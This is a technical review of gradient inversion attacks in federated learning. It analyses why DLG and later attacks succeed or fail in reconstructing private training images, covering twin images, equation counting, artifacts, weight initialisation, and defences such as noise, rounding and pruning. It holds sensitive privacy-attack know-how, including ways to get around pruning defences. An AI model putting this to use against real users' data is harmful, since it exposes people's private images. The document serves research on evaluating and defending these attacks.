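The simplest example is a logistic model, which is a classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a single layer of weights w. Suppose it has no bias. Its margin is μ = y · (w · x), which is positive when the model picks the right class and grows with its confidence. The loss is log(1 + exp(−μ)), and the gradient is

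∂ℓ/∂w = −y · x / (1 + exp(μ))

If every pixel becomes s times brighter, x grows by a factor of s and pushes the gradient up. The margin also grows to sμ, which pushes the gradient down because a more confident model has less to correct. The two effects cancel when

s / (1 + exp(sμ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(μ))

One solution is s = 1, the private image itself. For a margin of 0.5, the right-hand side is 1 / 2.65 ≈ 0.377, and s ≈ 5.02 is also a solution, since 5.02 / (1 + exp(2.51)) ≈ 5.02 / 13.3 ≈ 0.377. For example, with weights of 1 and −0.5, the pixels 0.6 and 0.2 have a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of (−0.227, −0.076). The pixels 3.01 and 1.00 have the same gradient.

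D is zero at both images, so DLG's objective has two global minima. D rises between them because the gradient at s = 3 is 45% larger than the observed one. A convex function cannot rise between two global minima, so the example also disproves the convexity assumption behind the theorem that Wei and colleagues cite.

Adding a bias to the model makes the gradients of the private image and its twin differ. Suppose the bias is currently 0, so that the margins stay the same. The bias gradient is −y / (1 + exp(μ)), which is −0.378 for the private image and −0.075 for the twin, so D is zero only at the private image. Geiping and colleagues prove more generally that if a network has a fully connected layer with a bias, and only fully connected layers come before it, the gradient determines the input uniquely, provided that the output errors of these layers are not all zero.

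The twin is brighter than the private image only if the private image's margin is below about 1.28. Above that, the twin is darker, and at a margin of 2.51 it is five times darker. Images that the model misclassifies have no twin. Training usually raises the margins, which makes the twins very dark. At a margin of 5, the twin is about 72 times darker than the private image, so a pixel at full brightness becomes 0.014, or 3.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

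The same thing happens in deep ReLU or Leaky ReLU networks without biases. Making the input s times brighter multiplies every layer's output by s, so the condition on s is the same for the whole network.

In an appendix to *R-GAP*, Zhu and Blaschko constructed a twin of a real image by giving their attack the observed gradient and the other margin that fits it. The twin was a darker copy of the real image. When they started DLG from the twin with a little noise added, it converged to the twin instead of the real image.

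They conclude that twins are an important reason why DLG is so sensitive to its starting image, particularly after some training. They argue that random noise tends to produce a network output close to the twin's, so DLG ends at the twin, and that any noise left by the optimiser stands out because the twin is so dark. In their view, an image of the same class starts closer to the private image and leads to it. The experiment shows that DLG can converge to a twin, but only from a start right next to one, so it does not show that runs from random noise end there.

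Twins also cannot have caused the LeNet failures described above, because that network has biases and uses the sigmoid, and the datasets have at least ten classes. With three or more classes and a known label, brightening the image changes the probabilities of the wrong classes relative to one another, so no single factor can restore all the output errors unless the wrong classes have equal scores. This kind of twin is therefore mostly limited to two-class networks without biases.

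*Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021) cites twin data as evidence that a gradient can contain too little information to recover an image, even when the gradient has far more entries than the image has pixels. In Zhu and Blaschko's case, however, the gradient lacks only the image's overall brightness. An attacker who ends at the twin can brighten it, and Zhu and Blaschko say that recovering either image breaches privacy.

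Less recognisable images can also share a gradient. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) describes the mapping from images to gradients as "far from being injective in general", so different images can have the same gradient. The paper attributes this to the shared weights of convolutional layers.

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and add a position embedding, a list of learned numbers that encodes where each patch belongs. In *APRIL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) hid the gradient of this embedding from the attacker, and matching the rest of the gradient then produced meaningless patterns that looked nothing like the private image. In their test on MNIST, the position embedding accounted for only 6,528 of about 7.1 million gradient entries, while removing a whole layer with about 590,000 entries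 did not have this effect, so the number of missing entries does not explain the failure. Unlike the twins in *R-GAP*, these patterns come from an optimiser rather than an equation, so their gradients may be extremely close to the observed one without being identical.

### What a restart can fix

At a false minimum D stays above zero, so the attacker can restart from different noise and keep the result with the lowest D. Geiping and colleagues gave L-BFGS 16 restarts in their comparison because it often fails from a bad start. If each run failed a quarter of the time, independently of the others, fewer than one image in 1,000 would fail five times in a row. But some images are harder than others, so the failures are not independent. Even with the restarts, the scores Geiping and colleagues measured on the small untrained network had a standard deviation of 12.7 dB around a mean of 46 dB.

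In Chen and Campbell's tests on a network with one convolutional and one fully connected layer, R-GAP recovered both test images with an MSE that rounds to zero. DLG's average MSE on the same two images was 2.0, far worse than a blank picture. The gradient contained enough information to recover the images, so DLG's failure was due to its optimiser.

Later attacks use the disagreement between runs. In *See through Gradients* (2021), every random seed produced recognisable content, but in slightly different positions. The attack therefore runs several seeds together and penalises each image for differing from the group's consensus. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty on vision transformers, because different starts still often end at different local minima. Its consensus is the pixel-by-pixel average.

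Restarts do not solve the problem of twins. A new run may well reach the private image, but D is also zero at the twin, so the attacker cannot tell from D which one to keep. Other knowledge can help, such as the limits on pixel values, which would rule out a twin that is five times too bright but not one that is darker than the original. Geiping and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which a trained network fits several inputs so well that their gradients are all zero, and no attack can distinguish those inputs using only the gradient.

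When every restart fails, the cause is harder to identify. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) investigates this using starting images that range from the private image itself to pure noise. On two modern classifiers, Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately from every start. On three others, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, it succeeded only when the start already resembled the private image. The paper attributes these failures mainly to a lack of information in the gradients, but notes that the experiment does not establish this.

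A second test in the same paper makes that explanation less convincing for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. It compares a small step towards the private image with the best of ten random smooth steps. On these two networks, the step towards the private image usually lowered the objective more, so a better optimiser might still succeed there. On MaxViT-T, the random steps rivalled it along most of the path.

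## Stray pixels and noise: where the artifacts come from

Even when a DLG run finds the right image, its copy can contain artifacts. These include a few wrong pixels, speckle over the whole picture, a change in brightness or contrast and, in batches, parts of one image inside another. Displaced objects and features typical of a whole class appear mainly with trained networks. Some artifacts arise because the gradient lacks information about the image, and others because the optimiser fails to extract information that the gradient contains.

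### Starting noise that stays in the image

DLG starts from random noise and changes the pixels only in ways that lower D, the distance between the dummy gradient and the observed one. Any noise that has no effect on D therefore stays in the image.

For example, suppose two pixels have the values 0.2 and 0.8, and the gradient depends only on their sum, 1. The attack starts at 1.1 and −0.5, which add up to 0.6. Gradient descent raises both pixels equally until the sum is right, at 1.3 and −0.3. The gradient now matches, but both pixels are wrong because D does not depend on their difference. Image viewers clip values to the range 0 to 1, so the first pixel appears white and the second black.

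A few undetermined combinations of this kind produce isolated wrong pixels, and many produce speckle. Pixels at the edge of an image are especially likely to be wrong because the kernel covers them less often. A 5 by 5 kernel that moves one pixel at a time covers a central pixel from 25 positions but a corner pixel from only one. With a stride of 2, the same kernel never covers the last row and column of a 32 by 32 image, so DLG would leave its starting noise there. Padding the image with a border of zeros can prevent this.

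Stopping a run early has a similar effect. The optimiser quickly corrects pixel combinations that strongly affect D but needs many more iterations to correct those that affect it weakly. Zhu and colleagues stopped after a fixed number of iterations and do not report whether a longer run would have removed their stray pixels.

DLG's objective also has no term that favours smooth images. When many images match the gradient, DLG tends to return one close to its starting noise. Later attacks add such a term, called a total variation penalty.

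An attacker can measure speckle without having the original. Zhu and Blaschko replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it and checked how much the image changed. They attacked the same small convolutional network with both DLG and R-GAP, their equation-solving method, and kept whichever result changed less. On CIFAR-10, the average MSE was 0.050 for DLG, 0.010 for R-GAP and 0.0069 for the selected images, so DLG must have produced the better copy of some images.

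### Counting equations

Whether a gradient determines an image depends partly on how many equations it provides. Zhu and Blaschko count these equations with a method they call rank analysis. They take one layer at a time, starting from the end of the network, and check whether an attacker who already knows the layer's output could work out its input.

Two main types of equation constrain a layer's inputs. A gradient constraint comes from the gradient of a single weight, which is a weighted sum of the inputs. A weight constraint comes from a single output, which is a different weighted sum of the inputs, with the layer's weights as coefficients. In the earlier example of a one-weight kernel that slides over two pixels, the gradient gave only the pixels' mean. If the weight is 2, the bias is 0 and the attacker knows that the outputs are 0.4 and 1.6, dividing each output by 2 gives the pixels,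 0.2 and 0.8.

To use a weight constraint, the attacker has to undo the activation function. This is possible for sigmoid, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so from a zero the attacker can tell only that the input was not positive, and can't use that constraint.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 unknown values. The first layer of the network in DLG's public code has 12 filters, each with 5 by 5 weights for each of the three colour channels, or 900 weights in total. With a stride of 2, each filter produces 16 by 16 outputs, so the layer produces 3,072 outputs. The table compares this layer with three variants.

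| First layer | Gradient constraints | Weight constraints | Total minus 3,072 unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 filters, stride 2 | 900 | 3,072 | 900 |
| 12 filters, stride 2, ReLU zeroes half the outputs | 900 | 1,536 | −636 |
| 3 filters, stride 2 | 225 | 768 | −2,079 |
| 3 filters, stride 1 | 225 | 3,072 | 225 |

The layer in the public code has 900 more equations than it needs. If ReLU zeroes half the outputs, it has 636 too few. With only three filters, it has 2,079 too few. Reducing the stride from 2 to 1 quadruples the number of outputs, and three filters are then enough (last row), which may be why removing the strides would have helped Zhu and colleagues' attack.

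The count slightly overstates the number of useful equations, because some repeat information from others. Chen and Campbell calculated the rank, which is the number of independent equations. For a layer with six 4 by 4 filters and a stride of 2, simple counting gives a shortfall of 1,434, but they found 1,470 because 36 equations are redundant. Multiplying one filter's gradient by the weights of the same or another filter and adding up the products gives a number that the attacker could already calculate from the layer's outputs, and six filters allow 36 such combinations. The 12-filter layer has 144 redundant equations, which still leaves 756 to spare.

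A layer can also get help from the layers before it. If an earlier layer turns 3,072 pixel values into 5,000 outputs, those outputs cannot vary independently, because every valid set of them comes from some image. This gives 1,928 further relations between the inputs of the next layer, which Zhu and Blaschko call virtual constraints. Their index for a layer is

index = inputs − weights − outputs − virtual constraints

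A network's index is the highest value among its layers. The attacker cannot recover the image completely if the index is positive, but can if it is negative and the equations are independent. Extra equations in later layers do not make up for a shortage in the first.

### How well the count predicted DLG's results

Zhu and Blaschko ran DLG against five small networks on CIFAR-10 images.

| Index | DLG's mean squared error |
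|---|---|
| −484 | 0.000000004 |
| −208 | 0.00027 |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

The index ranked all five networks correctly. The two that scored 405 had many more weights than the one that scored −484 but leaked much less, and their reconstruction errors were close to that of a blank picture. The total size of the gradient is therefore a poor guide to the risk. However, five networks are a small sample, and Zhu and Blaschko chose them to illustrate the analysis.

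Another of their experiments supports the idea of virtual constraints. They narrowed the second convolutional layer of the network they had attacked with both methods, so that an intermediate layer had too few constraints unless virtual ones were counted. R-GAP cannot use virtual constraints because they are non-linear, and its MSE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.010 to 1.4. DLG uses them automatically because it matches the whole gradient at once, and its MSE rose only from 0.050 to 0.053.

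The evidence from deeper networks is mixed. Zhu and Blaschko removed the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, from the third block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This raised the index substantially and nearly tripled the error of the attack by Geiping and colleagues. Removing the connection from the eighth block did not change the index and barely changed the error. Neither change reduced the network's accuracy. In a ResNet-101, however, the index stayed at about −14,000 whether or not they removed a connection. That value would suggest complete recovery in every case, but the MSE was 0.96 for the original network and 1.3 and 1.8 for the two variants. Zhu and Blaschko therefore describe the index as an upper bound on the risk, not a forecast for any one reconstruction.

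Chen and Campbell tested a similar measure on eight networks with one to three convolutional layers. The measure adds up the missing independent equations in all the convolutional layers, with more weight on layers near the input. They left out virtual constraints because including them had barely improved their reconstructions. A score of 0 means no equations are missing. The table shows six of the networks, with errors averaged over two images.

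| Convolutional layers | Score | MSE, R-GAP | MSE, DLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0000 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1,470 | 0.035 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.0000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | −2,266 | 0.053 | 0.93 |
| 3 | −2,772 | 0.055 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −6,211 | 0.041 | 0.095 |

The score predicted R-GAP's results fairly well. R-GAP produced exact copies on both networks that scored 0 and on none of the others. The score was close to useless for DLG, which failed on both networks that scored 0 and did best on the one with the worst score, where it produced good copies with artifacts.

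Virtual constraints can explain that last result. The first layer of this network turns the 3,072 pixel values into 12,544 outputs, and the second reduces them to 864. Taken alone, the second layer has 9,316 too few equations to determine its inputs. But those 12,544 inputs all come from 3,072 pixel values, which adds 9,472 relations between them, slightly more than the number missing. By Zhu and Blaschko's count, the gradient therefore determines the image.

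DLG's optimiser caused its failure on the larger network that scored 0, as it did on the smaller network. The MSE of 4 × 10¹⁷ means that pixel values had reached the hundreds of millions. Having enough equations is therefore necessary for a perfect copy but does not guarantee that DLG will find it. The equation count also leaves out how the weights are drawn, which Wang and colleagues found could alone decide whether DLG succeeded on a LeNet.

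R-GAP's errors also look different from DLG's. When equations are missing, R-GAP returns the solution with the smallest pixel values. In the example of two pixels that add up to 1, it would return 0.5 and 0.5, which is wrong but not speckled. This helps explain why its MSE stayed near 0.05 on networks where DLG's was close to 1. Chen and Campbell point out that the smallest solution is not necessarily the best, that errors carry over from each layer to the one before it, and that some systems of equations magnify small errors. R-GAP's images showed a checkerboard pattern, which became fainter when they corrected each layer's result with gradient matching.

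### Mixed and cut images in batches

The gradient of a batch adds contributions from several images, and an attack may divide the total among them wrongly. Suppose two images have pixels (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4) and the same output errors at a fully connected first layer. The weight gradients then depend only on the sums of corresponding pixels, 0.8 and 1.2. Swapping the second pixels gives (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8), which have the same sums. A larger swap would put the top half of one photograph above the bottom half of another.

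Blends are possible for the same reason. Even when the output errors differ, many pairs of mixed images still fit the layer's gradient, as long as the errors change to match. The gradients of later layers usually rule out most of these pairs, because mixing two images changes the features those layers receive, but they become less effective at this as the batch grows.

Zhu and Blaschko tested this on MNIST digits with a three-layer fully connected network. DLG recovered a batch of two digits perfectly, but sometimes returned a blend for a batch of five. R-GAP always returns a blend because it treats the combined gradient as if it came from one image.

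### Noise added to the gradient

Zhu and colleagues tested several defences in which the participant alters the gradient before sending it. These tests also show how DLG's images get worse as the gradient becomes less accurate.

The first defence was to add random noise to every entry of the gradient. Noise with a variance of 0.0001 did not prevent recovery. At 0.001, DLG still recovered the images, but with artifacts, and at 0.01 DLG failed. Gaussian noise and Laplacian noise, which produces more extreme values, had nearly the same effect.

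With a noisy gradient, a lower D can mean a worse image. In the public code's network, which has 85,036 gradient entries, noise with a variance of 0.0001 makes D about 8.5 at the private image. DLG can get below this value only by changing pixels to fit the noise. *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as matching a distorted target image. The paper's attack uses the observed gradient to steer a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic images. The reconstruction first approached the private image and then moved away from it towards the distorted one.

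Meng and colleagues used the same four noise levels as the 2019 tests, but with a different network and face images of 256 by 256 pixels. The accuracy figures in the table come from the 2019 paper and are for networks trained with each noise level to classify CIFAR-100 images.

| Noise variance | Accuracy | DLG in 2019 | PSNR, Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Recovers the image | 41.1 dB |
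| 0.0001 | 75.6% | Recovers the image | 28.0 dB |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | Recovers it with artifacts | 24.1 dB |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | Fails | 15.0 dB |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | Fails | 9.0 dB |

With noise of variance 0.01 added to the gradients, DLG scored 6.6 dB on the face images, the best earlier attack 13.9 dB and the new attack 15.0 dB. Even 15.0 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of 0.18. The figures for noisy gradients are optimistic, because they come from the point in each run where the image was closest to the original, and a real attacker would not know when to stop. The test on faces also favoured the diffusion model, which had been trained on photographs of faces. *GI-SMN* (2024), however, tested variances from 0.00001 to 0.1 and concluded that gradient inversion remains a threat under noise.

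The 2019 threshold for noise is therefore less firm than it first appeared, but it still roughly holds. Noise that strong is hard to use in practice because a variance of 0.01 reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%.

Having more equations than unknowns helps the attacker average out noise. Zhu and Blaschko found that widening every layer of a network improved reconstructions from noisy gradients. Widening only some layers may not help, because the layer with the fewest equations relative to its inputs still limits the result.

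### Rounding the gradient

Zhu and colleagues also tried sending the gradient at lower precision. Two common 16-bit number formats did not stop DLG. Rounding to 8-bit integers did, but the model's accuracy fell to 53.7%.

The type of rounding probably matters more than the number of bits. The 16-bit formats keep at least two significant digits for nearly all numbers, so small gradient entries stay fairly accurate. The 8-bit integers have 256 evenly spaced levels, spread wide enough to cover the largest entries, so many small entries round to zero.

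*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recovered recognisable images from gradients rounded to 3 bits. Its conditions were harder than DLG's in other ways too, since the images were 128 by 128 pixels and each participant trained on a batch of 16 for five rounds before sending anything.

Their attack addresses both causes of speckle. It adjusts a small version of the image with 3,072 values, rather than all 49,152 pixel values, and enlarges it to compute the gradient. This leaves fewer unknowns and forces the result to be smooth. A second network, trained to repair degraded photographs, then cleans up the image. Without the small version, the results were unrecognisable even after 20,000 iterations. Removing the repair network left them blurry and distorted, but with some of the structure visible. The repair network can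 add artifacts of its own, so fine detail in the final image is not reliable evidence about the private image.

Yue and colleagues recovered images even when the participant sent only the sign of each gradient entry. They attribute the low contrast of these images to the missing magnitudes. Standard image processing restored much of the contrast. Brightness errors can also occur with an exact gradient, as with the twin data described earlier.

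### Pruning the gradient

Pruning sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, pruning 1% to 10% of the entries had almost no effect on DLG. At 20% the images had obvious artifact pixels, and above that they were unrecognisable. Earlier work had pruned more than 99% of a gradient without reducing accuracy, by adding the pruned values back in later steps. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommended pruning as the most effective defence that does not require changes to training.

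DLG failed at such low levels largely because it adjusts its image to produce a gradient of zero at the pruned entries, where the true gradient is not zero. *Learning to Invert* (2022) identifies the same problem in attacks that use cosine distance. An attacker can avoid it by comparing only the remaining non-zero entries, which pruning does not change.

Pruning also has to remove most of the gradient's entries before there are fewer equations than unknown pixel values. According to *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks* (2024), accurate reconstruction is theoretically possible as long as the remaining entries outnumber the input values. In the public code's network, the input has 3,072 pixel values. Pruning 20% leaves about 68,000 entries and pruning 95% leaves about 4,250, while pruning 99% leaves only 850. This is a generous estimate of what an attacker can do, since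 rank analysis shows that entries in later layers cannot always replace those in the first.

In experiments with stronger attacks, the threshold was very different. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used the attack by Geiping and colleagues to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from the pruned gradients of a ResNet-18. The attacker also knew the labels and the private batch's normalisation statistics. The table shows results for single images.

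| Entries pruned | Test accuracy | Average LPIPS (lower means a closer copy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 0.19 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 |

Artifacts increased with pruning, but the images were still recognisable at 90%. Huang and colleagues conclude that protection may require pruning at least 99.9% of the entries, which reduced accuracy by about ten percentage points. They give the 2019 threshold as 70%, although that was only the highest level Zhu and colleagues tested. Yue and colleagues also recovered recognisable images after 95% pruning. The advice to prune more than 99% therefore holds up better than the 20% threshold, which reflected a weakness of DLG.

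Noise is harder to work around than pruning. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) found that attackers who know how a pruning defence works can bypass it. It also showed that a standard technique against random defences, simulating the defence many times and averaging the results, does not help against added noise. Averaging over other random numbers does not reveal the particular ones the participant added to the gradient.

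## Uniform against normal weights: the same network, opposite results

DLG can recover an image almost perfectly from an untrained network and fail completely on the same network with different random weights. In *SAPAG*, Wang and colleagues showed this by changing only the distribution of the initial weights. They attribute the failure to how squared distance treats a gradient with a few large entries and many tiny ones. Later tests suggest that the size of the weights matters more than the shape of their distribution.

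### The LeNet-5 experiment

Wang and colleagues attacked a LeNet-5 with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and sigmoid activations. In one version they drew the weights uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, as DLG's public code does. In the other they used Xavier normal initialisation, a common method that gives smaller weights to layers with more connections. They ran L-BFGS for up to 500 iterations in both cases and also tested their own attack, SAPAG. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

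| Dataset | DLG, uniform | DLG, normal | SAPAG, uniform | SAPAG, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.6 | −0.4 | 78.2 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.9 | 3.75 | 55.9 | 32.4 |
| LFW | 43.8 | −1.0 | 56.7 | 30.7 |

DLG's reconstructions were indistinguishable from the originals when the network's weights were drawn from a uniform distribution. When the weights came from a normal distribution instead, SSIM fell from 1.00 to less than 0.08, and all three of DLG's scores were far below those of a blank image.

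On two of the datasets, DLG's error was about the same as that of its starting noise. Noise with a variance of 1 has an expected MSE of about 1.11 against an MNIST digit, with 1 coming from the noise and 0.11 from the average squared pixel value. DLG's MSE on MNIST was 1.10. On the faces it was 1.27, which is also what the starting noise would score against a photograph of medium brightness. L-BFGS therefore probably stalled near the start in these runs. On CIFAR-100 the MSE was 0.64, so L-BFGS made some progress there.

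The gap is too large to be explained by luck with one or two seeds, but Wang and colleagues do not say how many images they attacked. Most of their PSNR figures are the reported MSE converted to decibels, which would happen if each score came from a single image or if they averaged the MSE over several images before converting it.

### The proposed mechanism

Wang and colleagues observed that normal weights gave smaller gradients than uniform weights, with more entries close to zero and a small proportion of large ones. The squared distance D then depends mostly on the large entries. Suppose a gradient has 1,000 entries, and the dummy gradient is wrong by 0.01 in 990 of them and by 1 in the other ten. The 990 small errors add 0.099 to D and the ten large ones add 10. The large errors therefore account for 99% of D, and the optimiser does little to correct the other entries, even if they contain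 most of the information about the picture.

SAPAG replaces squared distance with one based on a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped function of the difference between the gradients:

D = Q · (1 − exp(−‖∇W′ − ∇W‖² / σ²))

Q is a factor that gives more weight to layers near the input, and σ² is the variance of the observed gradient. For a single entry that is wrong by d, the derivative of this distance is

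(2Q · d / σ²) · exp(−d² / σ²)

The derivative of squared distance is 2d, which grows with the error. In SAPAG's derivative, the exponential eventually shrinks faster than d grows, so the derivative is close to zero for very large errors. The table compares the two for Q = 1 and σ = 1.

| Error d | Pull, squared distance | Pull, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
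| 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.0007 |

The pull is greatest at d = σ/√2 (about 0.71σ). Wang and colleagues put the maximum at d = σ, an algebra slip that does not affect the argument. In the example with 1,000 entries, σ would be about 0.1 if the errors were as large as the entries themselves. The ten large errors would then be ten times σ and have practically no pull, so the 990 small ones would drive the search. The large errors start to affect the search once they have shrunk to a few times σ, which can happen because all the entries depend on the same pixels.

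The table applies the formula to one entry at a time. As printed, the formula could also apply to the summed difference over a whole layer, but that would hardly work. For a layer with 900 entries, the sum at the start of an attack would be around 900σ² or more, and exp(−900) rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the optimiser would have no direction to follow.

### What the scores can and cannot confirm

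SAPAG's scores of 45.6 dB on MNIST and 32.4 dB on CIFAR-100 show that the gradients under normal weights still contained enough information to reconstruct the images. DLG therefore failed because its search did not find them.

The scores do not show that the kernel's treatment of large entries made the difference. SAPAG also weights the layers differently and forces the pixels to stay between 0 and 1 after each step, and Wang and colleagues did not test these changes separately. They report observing that gradient entries crowd near zero, but they give no measurements.

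The kernel has another effect that could explain the improvement. When the errors are small compared with σ, SAPAG's distance is almost exactly the squared distance multiplied by Q/σ². If a typical gradient entry is 0.001, σ² is one millionth, so the objective becomes about a million times larger. By default, PyTorch's L-BFGS stops when all the derivatives of its objective fall below 10⁻⁷. An attack on very small gradients could reach that threshold while the image is still noise, which would fit DLG's scores on MNIST and the faces. Multiplying DLG's distance by a large constant would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a run.

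### ResNet-18: L-BFGS against AdamW

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations and no strides larger than 1. They also ran DLG with AdamW, the optimiser used for SAPAG. AdamW divides each pixel's step by the recent size of that pixel's derivatives, so each pixel moves by roughly the learning rate whether the derivatives are huge or tiny. The table shows PSNR in decibels.

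| Weights | Dataset | DLG, L-BFGS | DLG, AdamW | SAPAG, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | CIFAR-100 | −27.1 | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| Uniform | LFW | −25.4 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| Uniform | ImageNet | −31.8 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Normal | CIFAR-100 | −0.7 | 9.4 | 19.0 |
| Normal | LFW | −1.1 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| Normal | ImageNet | −36.6 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

L-BFGS failed in every test, in two ways. With uniform weights on CIFAR-100, its MSE exploded to 511, so a typical pixel was off by about 23 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The MSE also exploded on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with both types of weights. With normal weights on CIFAR-100 and the faces, the MSE was 1.16 and 1.31, again close to that of untouched noise.

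AdamW prevented both problems, but DLG's PSNR was still lower than that of a blank picture, which would score about 11.5 dB on CIFAR-100. Its SSIM was between 0.56 and 0.76, though, so the reconstructions had much of the right pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute the low PSNR on this network mainly to background noise and differences in brightness. SAPAG did better on every dataset, with an SSIM between 0.83 and 0.95. Since SAPAG and this version of DLG used the same optimiser, the gain must come from SAPAG's other changes.

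Wang and colleagues allowed AdamW 20,000 iterations and L-BFGS only 500, although one L-BFGS iteration can include up to 20 updates. A longer L-BFGS run would probably not have recovered an image whose pixel values had already exploded. On LeNet-5, where L-BFGS was stable enough to finish, they found that it converged faster, with the main shapes visible after 50 iterations. On ResNet-18, SAPAG with AdamW needed about 6,000 iterations to reach that stage.

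In Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 results, DLG scored slightly better with normal weights than with uniform weights on CIFAR-100, and about 2 dB worse on the other two datasets. These scores do not support their claim that DLG with AdamW could recover images on ResNet-18 only with uniform weights. The large difference between the two distributions on LeNet-5 therefore does not hold for every network.

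SAPAG also recovered a batch of eight CIFAR-100 images from a ResNet-18 with normal weights in 20,000 iterations, the same number as for a single image. The main colours appeared before the shapes. The images came out in a different order, as expected for a batch, and one showed a whale cut in half. Wang and colleagues then attacked a small language model with uniformly drawn embeddings. SAPAG recovered most of the key words in two passages, but with repetitions and partly in the wrong order. DLG recovered fewer key words.

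### Size or shape?

The experiment changed more than the shape of the distribution. Weights drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 have a standard deviation of 0.289. For Xavier normal weights, PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) gives the formula

standard deviation = gain · √(2 / (inputs + outputs))

Wang and colleagues set the gain to 1. A middle layer of their LeNet-5 has 12 input and 12 output channels and 5 by 5 kernels, so both counts are 300 and the standard deviation is √(2/600) ≈ 0.058. The normal weights in that layer were therefore a fifth as large as the uniform ones. The formula covers only weights, and Wang and colleagues do not say how they drew the biases.

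A fivefold difference in weight size has a large effect in a sigmoid network. A middle layer multiplies a small random change in its 300 inputs by about √300 times the standard deviation of its weights, and then by the slope of the sigmoid, which is at most 1/4. The combined factor is at most about √300 · 0.058 / 4 ≈ 0.25 with the Xavier weights, but can reach 1.25 with the uniform weights. Over three such layers, the Xavier network shrinks the change to 1/64 of its original size or less, while the uniform network may preserve it.

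The last layer of the Xavier network therefore receives nearly the same features for every image. DLG can match most of that layer's gradient by finding the right label, whatever the picture looks like. The output errors also shrink as they pass back towards the first layer, so the gradients there are tiny, even though they contain the most information about individual pixels. This would produce the pattern that Wang and colleagues observed, with a few large entries and many close to zero. Small weights may thus cause DLG to fail by making the gradient uneven.

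Shape alone also may not matter much, because each output of a middle layer is a sum of 300 weighted inputs, which is approximately normally distributed whether the weights are uniform or normal. The two types of weights should therefore produce similar outputs if their standard deviations are equal. The ResNet-18 results also fit this explanation, because the difference in results between the two distributions nearly disappeared when DLG used AdamW, which largely ignores the size of the derivatives.

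Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), compared uniform weights drawn from two different ranges. They noticed that the code for DLG and several attacks derived from it replaces PyTorch's default weights with uniform ones between −0.5 and 0.5. The default weights are also uniform, but their limits are ±1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. For a layer with 300 inputs, the limits are ±0.058, almost nine times narrower. On CIFAR-10 images, DLG's reconstructions from the same random starts were much noisier with the default weights than with the wider ones. Even with the wider weights, the attack depended on a good choice of starting noise.

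This is the most direct evidence that the size of the weights matters, but it consists of a few pictures without scores. It also doesn't explain why DLG apparently returned noisy images instead of failing outright with PyTorch's default weights, which have an even smaller standard deviation in such a layer than Xavier normal weights (0.033 compared with 0.058). The two experiments may have differed in their networks, biases or number of iterations, or the shape of the distribution may also have some effect.

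### Other comparisons of initial weights

*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared four weight distributions on a LeNet, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. The same ten images were attacked three times with each distribution. Uniform weights between −0.5 and 0.5 leaked the most, followed by normal weights with a variance of 0.5. Xavier and Kaiming weights, which get smaller as layers get wider, leaked the least.

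The wide normal weights leaked more than the two narrower types, so a normal distribution does not in itself protect the image. But they leaked less than the uniform weights, even though their standard deviation of 0.71 is more than twice as large. Wider weights are therefore not always better for the attacker. In a sigmoid network, very large weights push the activation functions into their flat regions, where changes in the image again have little effect.

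Zhang and colleagues added noise to the gradients in this test, which Wang and colleagues did not. Let J be the table of second derivatives that links changes in the image to changes in the gradient. For small noise and an ideal attacker, the expected squared error of the reconstruction is proportional to

1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + …

where the λs are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ. Each λ measures how strongly the gradient responds to one combination of pixels. If the response is weak, λ is small and a little noise in the gradient causes a large error in the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Xavier and Kaiming weights produce more of these weak responses because they keep the activations in a normal range. The ranking may partly reflect the noise itself, since a fixed amount of noise does less damage to a larger gradient.

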